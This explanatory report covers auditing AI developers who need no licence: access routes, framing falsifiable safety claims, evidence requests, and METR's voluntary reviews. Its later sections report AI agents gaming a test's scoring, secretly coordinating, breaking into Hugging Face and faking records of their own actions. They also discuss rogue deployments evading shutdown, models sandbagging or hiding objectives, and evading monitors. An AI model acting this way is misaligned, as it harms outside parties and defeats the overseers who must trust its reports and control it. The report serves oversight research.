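# Auditing AI developers that need no licence: voluntary, contractual and compelled access

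## Why the absence of a licence matters to an auditor

In an AI audit, an outside party uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria. A company may state, for example, that its model refuses to help with biological weapons, that only a small team can copy the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model), or that a safety committee reviews every release. A statement like these about a developer's models, safeguards or practices is a safety claim if evidence could support or refute it.

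Auditors need access to check a developer's safety claims. A licensing regime legally bars developers from training or releasing a model without prior official permission, so an inspector can treat access as a condition of operating. Most AI developers need no licence and don't have to give anyone access. An auditor must therefore get access some other way, and the way they get it considerably affects what they see.

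### What a licence gives an inspector

In the United States, for example, nobody may build or run a commercial nuclear reactor without a licence from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the duty to admit inspectors comes with the licence. The Commission's *§ 50.70 Inspections* (2014) requires both applicants and licence holders to let the Commission's representatives inspect records, premises, activities and nuclear materials related to the licence. Because this covers applicants, the right to inspect begins before the plant runs, when a company that refuses can be denied a licence.

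The rule requires the operator to give inspectors a rent-free office with heat, light and janitorial service, private enough that nobody can overhear them or look in. For a site with a single reactor, the suggested size is 250 square feet. Once resident inspectors have shown identification and met the site's security and radiation rules, they get the same immediate access as regular plant employees. The operator must also make sure that its staff do not warn anyone that an inspector has arrived.

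Nearby sections of the regulations cover what an inspector needs once inside. The table of contents of *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of these regulations, lists duties to keep records and make reports, a section on the completeness and accuracy of information, powers to suspend or revoke a licence for cause, and criminal penalties. An inspector working under such rules can arrive unannounced, ask for a document and expect it to exist.

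A licence gives a regulator a right of access but does not guarantee that the regulator will use it fully. In March 2026 the Commission voted to scale back its inspection programme. Together with changes from 2025 and others still only proposed, the vote cuts baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the Commission's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Inspectors will do some of the work remotely, where documents and interviews suffice. The Commission argues that the reactors' performance has improved since 2000 and that several kinds of inspection were finding very little. But two resident inspectors remain at each operating plant, and the Commission keeps its full legal right of access, whereas an auditor who works by invitation has no such right.

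The Institute for Law and AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum on US law written while President Biden's executive order on AI was still in force, describes a licensing regime for AI. The regime would require licences for specialised hardware and for creating and disseminating frontier models (the most capable of their day). The memorandum concludes that a full regime would almost certainly need new legislation, though the US government's existing powers could supply parts of it.

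Dean Ball argues against licensing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He says the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for a single licensing body to understand, and that a licence would concentrate too much power in a body that industry or its opponents could pressure. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wants the private sector to do much of the work of verifying safety claims. These are serious objections to a licence, but they don't solve the access problem, because a private verifier needs the developer's records as much as a government inspector does.

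### Unlicensed does not mean unregulated

People often run together three legal situations that leave an auditor in quite different positions.

If a developer needs no licence and has no duties specific to AI, it may turn an auditor away without giving a reason. General law still applies, so a government can investigate an AI company for deceiving its customers, as it could any other company. The Institute for Law and AI counts the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection powers among the more promising existing tools. But a private auditor doesn't have those powers and must rely on persuasion or on whatever access customers or insurers can get the developer to grant.

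Some legislatures impose duties on developers without requiring official approval before they release a model. A developer may have to publish a safety framework, which describes how it will manage serious risks, or report incidents to an authority, and it can be penalised for failing to do so. The auditor gains only the access that the statute names, which may be none. A duty to publish still helps, because it gives the auditor a dated safety claim to check. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That may well be right, but an auditor still has to find out whether the company does what its document describes.

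Some laws require registration or assessment rather than a licence, but have much the same effect because a company may not offer its product to the public until it has passed an official check. China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, work roughly this way. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that providers whose models could sway public opinion or mobilise people must register them and pass a security assessment before deployment. Filing is routine. Digital Policy Alert (2026) recorded 72 new services and 49 new applications in a single announcement in May 2026. A service that skips filing risks a takedown, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), and app stores must verify compliance before they list a service. But the Measures cover services offered to the public and exclude internal research and use,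 as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes, so a model that a company runs only for its own engineers is not subject to the check.

In late 2026, China has something close to a licence for public services, while the European Union, under its AI Act, and the states of California, New York and Illinois impose duties without one. The US federal government has neither a licence nor such duties. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) found no binding federal AI legislation as of early 2026, and the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) expressly authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. Some observers dispute that description. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the government's intervention against two Anthropic models in June 2026 a licensing regime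 in effect.

### What an audit examines, and how deeply

The field's vocabulary is still settling. The fullest attempt to define it is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with several dozen authors from auditing bodies, universities and policy institutes. It uses "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, and "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of models or of the organisations that run them. It defines an audit as verifying a company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information.

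In everyday use, "evaluation" has a narrower meaning: a test of what a model can do or tends to do, which is one possible part of an audit. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses nearly all dangerous requests in a test set. A second evaluation could confirm the number, but it would not show whether the company released the version it tested, whether it ran the test several times and published the best result, or whether anyone with authority over the release saw the score. An auditor has to ask about all of that, which is why Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole organisation, including its hardware, its governance and the models it uses only internally.

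An auditor can have three levels of access to the model itself. Black-box access lets the auditor only send queries and read the replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the reasoning text that the model writes before it answers. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights and the computations inside the model. If the claim being checked is that the model refuses dangerous requests, a black-box auditor learns that it refused the particular requests sent. A grey-box auditor may also find a remark in the reasoning text that this is probably a test. A white-box auditor can look for signs that the dangerous knowledge remains in the model despite the refusals.

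None of these depths helps an auditor verify a claim about people or procedures. An auditor with a complete copy of the weights still wouldn't know how many employees can copy them. To find out, the auditor needs access logs, internal policies and probably an interview with the security team. Brundage and colleagues therefore list training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews alongside model internals. How much of this an audit requires depends on how confident its readers need to be, and Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to describe that confidence.

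### Why public information falls short

Most outside assessments of AI still rely on publicly available information and products. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this work is valuable and that companies could publish more, but they doubt that publication alone could ever be enough.

Publication cannot replace an audit, partly because developers often have legitimate reasons to keep information confidential. A precise account of how a safeguard works also shows people how to break it, and developers already withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Requiring them to publish everything would therefore create some of the danger that the audit is meant to reduce. Published material also takes expertise to interpret. Test results rarely come with the exact test conditions or with grounds for thinking that they carry over to ordinary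 use, and readers cannot tell whether the company softened or left out bad results. Financial auditing handles a similar problem by letting an independent expert examine the confidential books and publish an opinion on them, and the proposal borrows that arrangement.

The paper predicts that the shortfall will grow. A company may keep its most dangerous systems in-house, or give selected customers a version with fewer guardrails, and tests of the public product reveal little about either. When several models work together, the final answer is a poor guide to how the system reached it. A capable model may also perform badly in a test on purpose, which is especially a problem for an auditor who can see only the model's replies.

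There is some evidence that privileged access makes a practical difference. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government testing bodies, found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. But those developers had all agreed to the tests, so the cases are a weak guide to what an auditor would find at a company that would rather refuse access.

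### Routes to the evidence, and who can use them

An auditor with no licence condition to invoke has five routes to evidence. They differ mainly in what obliges the developer to cooperate.

| Route | Why the developer cooperates | What a refusal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Consent (voluntary access) | It chooses to, and may limit or end the access | Nothing in law; perhaps some goodwill |
| Contract | It signed an agreement that grants access, such as a procurement contract or an insurance policy | A breach of contract, and possibly the sale or the cover |
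| Compelled disclosure | A legal order demands documents, data or testimony | Court enforcement or penalties |
| Compelled model access | A legal order demands access to the model, or to the systems that run it, so that others can test it | Penalties under the law behind the order |
| Evidence gathered without cooperation | It need not; the auditor tests the public product and works from published documents and outside witnesses | Nothing, though the developer may close the auditor's account |

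Much of the access to developers' models currently depends on their consent. The June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that coverage has gaps if major developers decline. Private auditing under the White House's accord with AI companies is also voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026, but a company that misses the date does not lose permission to operate.

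Voluntary and contractual access can look alike, because a developer that lets an auditor in voluntarily will usually want a signed agreement first. These agreements are mostly written case by case, and outsiders rarely see the terms. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Access is contractual in any useful sense only if the developer would break a promise by ending it immediately, so a nondisclosure agreement that binds only the auditor leaves access voluntary.

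The power to make a developer disclose information does not necessarily include the power to test its model. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers, including the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Such a report contains the company's account of its own tests and does not let the government run new ones. The same limit applies to a civil investigative demand, an order that an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission can use to require documents, answers or testimony before it sues.

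Only governments and courts can compel a developer to give access. A government may also be a customer or a tester invited by the developer, and its power over the developer differs in each role. Private auditors have expertise but no power to compel access, and the developer often pays them, which is a reason to worry about their independence. The developer holds the evidence and has some reason to share it, because an audit can catch a fault before it causes an incident, reassure a hesitant buyer or serve as evidence in court. But audits cost money, and Brundage and colleagues warn that if only careful companies pay for them, less careful competitors can make similar claims at lower expense.

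Customers and insurers come closest to having a licensing authority's power over a developer. A hospital or ministry can refuse to buy a system that hasn't been audited. An insurer can refuse cover, and some already exclude harms from AI because the risks are new, poorly understood and possibly catastrophic. Either can require access for auditors in its contract. But a developer that dislikes the terms can look for another customer or insurer, whereas a US reactor operator has no alternative to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

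## Turning a safety claim into a list of evidence to request

An auditor who can get access to a developer still has to specify what evidence they want, preferably before any arrives. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides an audit into developing it, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. The list of requests belongs to the development stage. Writing down in advance what would count against a claim makes it harder for the auditor to explain such a finding away.

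The auditor first states the claim in a form that evidence could refute and specifies the system and period it covers. The auditor then lists the findings that would refute the claim and the record, test or interview that would reveal each one.

### Stating the claim so that it could be false

A hypothetical developer starts 1 million internal agent runs in a quarter. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and a run is one task from start to finish. The developer claims that no unauthorised action by an agent on an outside system went undetected.

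The claim is weaker than it seems. It would still be true if an agent broke into another company's server and set off an alarm, because someone would have detected the break-in. The developer could also reinterpret the claim after an awkward discovery. It is unclear whether an action counts as detected if the server's owner reports it to the developer three weeks later, or as authorised if a manager told the agent to probe the server but the owner never agreed.

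A version of the claim that could be proved false might read, "Between 1 July and 30 September 2026, in all 1 million runs, every action that an agent took on a computer system outside the company either fell within the task's written permissions or raised an alert that a member of staff reviewed within 24 hours." The auditor and the developer can argue about the 24-hour limit, or about whether written permissions must include the owner's consent, but they should settle the wording in advance and have a manager sign it. A developer that rejects the more specific wording should at least say which part it cannot promise.

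"All 1 million runs" specifies the system as well as the period. It includes unreleased models, unattended overnight jobs, and runs that crashed halfway.

One unauthorised action that nobody caught in time would refute the claim. The evidence might be a network connection outside the task's permissions with no matching alert, an alert that sat unopened for a week, a complaint from the owner of the outside system, or an engineer's recollection. Other findings would weaken the claim without showing that an agent escaped. For example, the developer may have deleted its network logs for August, or its monitoring software may miss half of the unauthorised actions that testers plant. Either finding would remove much of the developer's reason for saying that no agent escaped.

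The developer's alerts alone are not enough evidence, because an action the monitor missed leaves no alert. At least one item on the list therefore has to come from a source independent of the monitor, such as the company's network equipment or the outside system's owner.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, offer a useful test for each pairing of a finding with its evidence. They call a safety claim fragile, even if it is true, when an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions or when what the evidence shows does not justify what the developer asserts.

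### How much of the model to ask for

Some claims concern the model itself, such as that it cannot help design a pathogen or that it has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu argue that a model's outward behaviour is enough to show a capability or put bounds on its bias. Behaviour cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during a test can give the same answers as a model without one.

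For a claim of that kind, the auditor needs evidence from inside the model. Researchers cited by Seth and Sankarapu trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on a model's internal activity. In realistic tests of concealment, the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But current law does not give independent evaluators the access these probes require, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that methods for reading a model's internals are too immature to settle these claims alone.

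*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) provides terms for requesting access. It defines three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each combining access to the model, information about it and time to work. Each higher level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
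|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, including to versions saved during training and a version without training to refuse harmful requests; reasoning text; safety filters on or off | Topics in the training data; standing instructions to the model; assertions about internal tests; safeguards and their measured performance | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models that pose low systemic risk |
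| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model selects its words; the probability it gave each word; the filters' responses | Connections to tools and data; operating settings; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full view of the model's internal computations; further training towards any objective the evaluator specifies; direct access to the filters | Full internal test reports and transcripts; breakdown of training data; design of the software around agents; staff access rules | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, release decisions that depend on the results, or cases where privacy-preserving tools can protect the model |

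With AL1, an evaluator will probably find only the obvious vulnerabilities, and Charnock and colleagues say it supports no more than basic assurance. With AL2, the evaluator can train the model further to bring out behaviour that its safety training had suppressed. The evaluator can also see how likely the model was to give each answer, and so get steadier estimates from fewer queries. With AL3, the evaluator can change the model's internal states, which sometimes exposes dangerous capabilities that questioning the model misses.

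Each step up in access also reveals more about the model. Word probabilities, for example, can help an outsider work out its size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless think developers could grant AL2 now, using confidentiality agreements and interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers. When they wrote, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box methods on a model with private weights.

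Evaluators have often had far less time than the table suggests. Two outside groups had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A short deadline also makes extra documents less useful, because evaluators have less time to read them. Documents cannot replace access to the model either, because a hidden trigger planted in training is very hard to find by querying alone, even with the full training data.

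A request should name the item itself, such as reasoning text, because sources classify access differently. Charnock and colleagues class reasoning text as black-box access, while the glossary provided by Brundage and colleagues classes it as grey-box. AL1 to AL3 describe what an evaluator receives and are distinct from the similarly named assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4.

Charnock and colleagues believe their levels correspond to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign. They acknowledge the Code leaves room for disagreement, so an auditor should not tell a developer that the Code plainly requires AL2.

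Even with AL3, the auditor could not verify the claim about the 1 million runs without the company's records, because the claim is about what agents did between July and September.

### Records and interviews

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists records a developer might hold, with a test for each. The paper is for internal auditors, who work for the company and report to its board, but an outside auditor can ask for the same things.

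They would test a safety framework by looking for occasions when it stopped or materially changed a decision. If there are none, the framework may never have constrained anybody. They would read unredacted board and risk committee minutes to find out whether a release went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. They would also compare cryptographic fingerprints of the model the safety team tested and the model in use, and search the history of the training code for undocumented changes. For each reported incident, they would check whether there was a suitable response, such as a model update or a stronger control.

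Records of how the company allocates its computing power are useful because every model run uses computing power. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare declared use with logged use, since a gap may point to work the company has lost track of or is hiding. If the invented developer's register lists 1 million runs but its machines did noticeably more work than those runs would need, the auditor can check a sample of the excess for unregistered runs. This comparison is technically difficult, and Brundage and colleagues expect less thorough audits to accept the company's figures without checking them.

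Interviews can show how a procedure works on an ordinary day. For the 1 million runs, the auditor should speak to the staff who review alerts as well as the manager who designed the process. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of innocent runs, the same error rate as the probes that Seth and Sankarapu describe, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms in the quarter, or more than 100 a day. Staff on the night shift will know whether anyone reads them all, which probably won't be recorded in the written policy.

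Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the US credit-reporting company, as a warning against relying on governance records alone. The company had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies, which could have satisfied an auditor who read nothing else. Yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

The records must also still exist when the auditor arrives. In a sample finding that Gomez and colleagues invented, a company's routine deletion removes key data before anyone investigates an incident. They suggest keeping flagged sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days, as one remedy. But if the invented developer kept all its logs for 90 days and the audit began at the end of October, the logs for July would be gone. The auditor should therefore first ask the developer to suspend deletion.

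### How an audit can be right about a part and wrong about the company

An auditor can examine one system carefully, describe it accurately and still mislead readers about the developer. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens. Each suggests evidence to add to the list.

The auditor may examine the wrong system, because a developer runs many models at once, including research versions, partner previews, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The best-known product is often the easiest to audit and may be the best behaved. For the 1 million runs, the auditor should ask for a list of every model that powered an agent and how many runs each one powered. These counts should add up to 1 million.

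The company may change the configuration without changing the model, for example by rewriting the standing instructions, connecting a new tool or raising the threshold at which the monitor sends an alert. If agents gained the ability to send email on 15 August, a test of the July configuration provides little evidence about how they behaved in September. The auditor needs a dated history of these settings and should make sure that any new test uses a configuration that was in operation.

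Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still contribute to harm when software splits the job into a long chain of small steps. Suppose one agent has no network access but can save a script in a shared folder, and another has network access and routinely runs whatever is in the folder. Each agent's log looks ordinary on its own, so to catch this the auditor needs records that follow a file or an instruction from one run to the next. Conversely, Brundage and colleagues point out that strong surrounding controls may keep the risk low even when the model has worrying tendencies, so a bad result for one component doesn't necessarily mean the whole system is unsafe.

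The fourth error is to check security at the wrong boundary. A company may guard its public service with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring but protect the stored weights or training machines less well. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen. In the example, the monitor may cover only one internet gateway while some agents hold passwords for a cloud account that connects to the internet another way. The auditor should ask for a list of every route out of the network and every credential that an agent could use.

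Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing a whole company is hard to achieve. A narrower audit can still be useful if its conclusion is equally narrow. "We checked the coding agents for September" is defensible as long as nobody reports it as a finding about the developer as a whole.

### The evidence for the 1 million runs

The table below compares the resulting list with three kinds of access. A public interface is open to any customer. A document order is a legal demand for existing records, but not testimony. Staff-level access here means having the permissions of an engineer who runs agents, and being allowed to interview colleagues and test the monitor.

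| Evidence | Public interface | Document order | Staff-level access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written permissions for each task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Register of runs, with the model and settings used in each | No | Yes, as a copy | Yes, and the auditor can search it directly |
| Network logs that the monitor does not control | No | Yes, if they still exist | Yes, if they still exist |
| Computing records to compare with the register | No | Yes | Perhaps; another team may hold them |
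| Alerts, with the time and result of each review | No | Yes | Yes |
| Routes out of the network and credentials open to agents | No | Yes, where someone has documented them | Yes, and the auditor can try them |
| Planted unauthorised actions, to see what the monitor misses | No | Reports of past tests only | Yes |
| Repeat runs in the original configuration | Public models only, in a different setting | No | Yes, if the company kept the configuration |
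| Interviews with alert reviewers and engineers | No | No | Yes |
| Incident reports and board minutes | No | Yes | Perhaps not; engineers rarely see board papers |
| Complaints from owners of outside systems | No | Yes, if the developer received them | Only if the legal team shares them |
| The outside systems' own logs | No | No, unless the order also goes to their owners | No |

The public interface provides almost no evidence, because the claim concerns private runs, some of them on models that no customer can reach. A document order would produce most of the written record. It might also reach records that staff-level access would not, such as board minutes and legal complaints, which an engineer has no permission to view. But the documents contain only what the company recorded, so they would not reveal an action that both its monitor and its network logs missed. Staff-level access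 lets the auditor test for that gap by planting an unauthorised action and checking whether anyone notices.

None of the three supplies the logs of the outside systems, which are the evidence least under the developer's control. The auditor would have to ask the systems' owners for them, and can't ask every owner. A practical choice is to list the outside addresses that agents contacted most often, add any that appear in the network logs but in no task's permissions, and ask the owners of those addresses whether they saw anything they had not allowed.

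## What voluntary reviews have been allowed to see and what they found

Developers have let outsiders see some of the evidence on that list, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Most of the reviewers came from METR, a US non-profit that studies whether AI models could act autonomously in dangerous ways. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for this work but accepts access to models and free use of them.

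METR describes its first tests, of GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023, as informal pilots or research collaborations, and rejects the label "audit" that some people gave them. It had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected the findings to affect a release. METR could not train GPT-4 further and never had access to the version that OpenAI released.

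### Checking the developer's own analysis

In 2025 METR reviewed two developers' own safety analyses. The first concerned gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish. Anyone could then download the model and train it further, so OpenAI tried training it for harmful purposes to see whether it would reach the "High" danger level for biology and chemistry or for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI asked outsiders to check its method because few of them have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

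METR saw a draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a trial on another model, o4-mini. It also met the researchers. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that would improve the tests or add new ones, and that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR considered five of the urgent ones done and the sixth, a request for clear criteria for the "High" level, only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them, so the reviewers helped improve the experiment without learning what result would have counted as "High".

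OpenAI also had to approve METR's post about the review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. METR says that its conclusions did not change. The removed reference was part of METR's discussion of the missing criteria, the only urgent point still unresolved.

Anthropic gave METR a closer look at its own analysis. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR began its review on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared, including unredacted drafts, a critique by another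 Anthropic team and samples of test data.

METR also gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its assessment would depend on, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. It had used a similar list that summer for OpenAI's GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its test results.

At least one of Anthropic's answers needed correcting. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning text. This matters because a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, making its reasoning look more innocent than it is. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A tester who could only query the model would not have had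 Anthropic's answer to question. But the correction also depended on Anthropic looking for evidence against its own earlier statement and disclosing it.

METR tried to reduce this dependence by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately, but it managed to interview only one person, and that interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much its training effort had grown from one model to the next. In a later comment, METR said that it had assumed good faith for many claims and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

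METR agreed that the risk was low, but its final review still listed nine minor and three significant issues. Its main objection was that a model might act on bad aims by something like instinct, without writing them in its reasoning, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. Anthropic had a right to review the text before publication but changed nothing. It also invited METR, which had seen the deleted passages, to comment publicly on the redactions, and METR found them justified.

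METR (2026) did similar work on two successive versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. This time it saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In May 2026 it also reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research. Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, reviewed one of OpenAI's safety analyses and mostly agreed with it.

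In each of these reviews, the developer had already decided which risks to analyse and what to argue about them. METR wanted outsiders to make their own assessments as well, and in late 2025 it announced a plan to assess whole companies periodically (METR, 2025).

### Four companies and a silent exit

The first assessment of this kind covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It also examined how well such a group could survive the companies' attempts to find and shut it down.

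Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the reasoning text. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing. METR combined this with its own tests, published documents and the results of a separate exercise at Anthropic. METR says that in that exercise one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

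METR assessed whether the companies' agents had the means, motive and opportunity for a rogue deployment. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small one, but lacked the means to make it hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months. Testing the companies' public products could not have supported this conclusion, because it depends on how each company supervises the agents its own staff use.

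METR wrote a private report for each company and a public report, which ran to over 300 pages, according to METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy. The companies decided which non-public facts about themselves could appear in the public report, but they had no right to approve it as a whole. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR called these terms a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that had required a company's approval.

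METR also let participants withdraw for any reason, without the public being told, at any point before they approved the release of non-public information. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could apparently have read METR's conclusions about itself and then left. If six companies had started and the two with the worst results had withdrawn, the published report would still have covered four companies. There is no sign that this happened, but readers could not tell from the report whether it had.

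The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR is unusually frank that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the silent exit option and made METR slower to object to redactions. For the same reason, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It still stands by its conclusions. Leaving out a claim that one can't defend is ordinary editing, but the lack of comparisons is a greater loss, because a customer or insurer choosing among the four companies would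 want to know which controls its agents best.

The better terms did not carry over to the next review. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had access to the model's reasoning text, a version METR calls "railfree" (apparently one without the usual safeguards), and updated answers from the four-company questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal team again had to approve the post.

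### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness.

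METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. On 8 July some agents, mostly those with impossible tasks, were looking for ways to cheat when they discovered they could leave messages in a software store they all used. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, many of them about how to fool the program that would score their work.

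The attack grew out of this effort. On 11 July about 700 agents joined in, and one ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers. METR found that the agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the scoring worked, and less for answers to steal. Many acknowledged in their reasoning text that the attack was outside their assigned task. The agents lost access to Hugging Face's systems on 13 July.

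OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher under contract to METR to investigate. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits. METR used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for data, but it could not search OpenAI's systems itself or query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

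OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, on matters such as which models took part, what instructions they had received and whether they had concealed their actions. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes, as well as how training had produced the behaviour and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July, when the period under investigation ended. The Decoder reports that METR thinks getting to the root causes could take weeks or months of investigation.

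The evidence improved considerably between visits:

| Visit | Transcripts of agents' work | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | Roughly 30% of activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% of activity on the main message board |

OpenAI had selected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, METR took 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack. For only three of those 15 did its set include a transcript from the agent that wrote the message. OpenAI then ran a larger check, arrived at the 30% figure and invited METR back to examine a fuller collection.

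The investigators did not learn until their return visit, when they had the fuller collection, that some agents had faked parts of the record of their own actions, apparently as small experiments. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the public would not have heard about it. OpenAI deserves credit for sharing more than it first offered, but the decision was OpenAI's alone. When the team proposed a broader set on 3 August, OpenAI chose to proceed with the smaller one.

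Most transcripts were too long for METR's team of three to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, which made it an awkward choice. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also found that the analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying, and it could not rule out that they had deliberately misled the team. METR believes it could not have done the work in the time available without them.

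Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, described the result as "not exactly a complete study", which is fair. The sequence of events is still fairly well established, because the investigators tested the completeness of their data by sampling and checked their reconstructed timeline against exact times from OpenAI. Their account of why the agents acted as they did is less certain, because it depends more on summaries by unreliable software.

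OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It limited the investigators to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas their private report contained over 100. Its feedback also led to corrections and to changes in emphasis and tone. METR writes that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement during drafting and redaction.

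### Deeper access and a shorter public account

Another review at OpenAI overlapped with the investigation. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They wanted to estimate how much agent activity the system covered and whether agents could disable or avoid it, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The pilot also tested what deep access for outsiders might look like.

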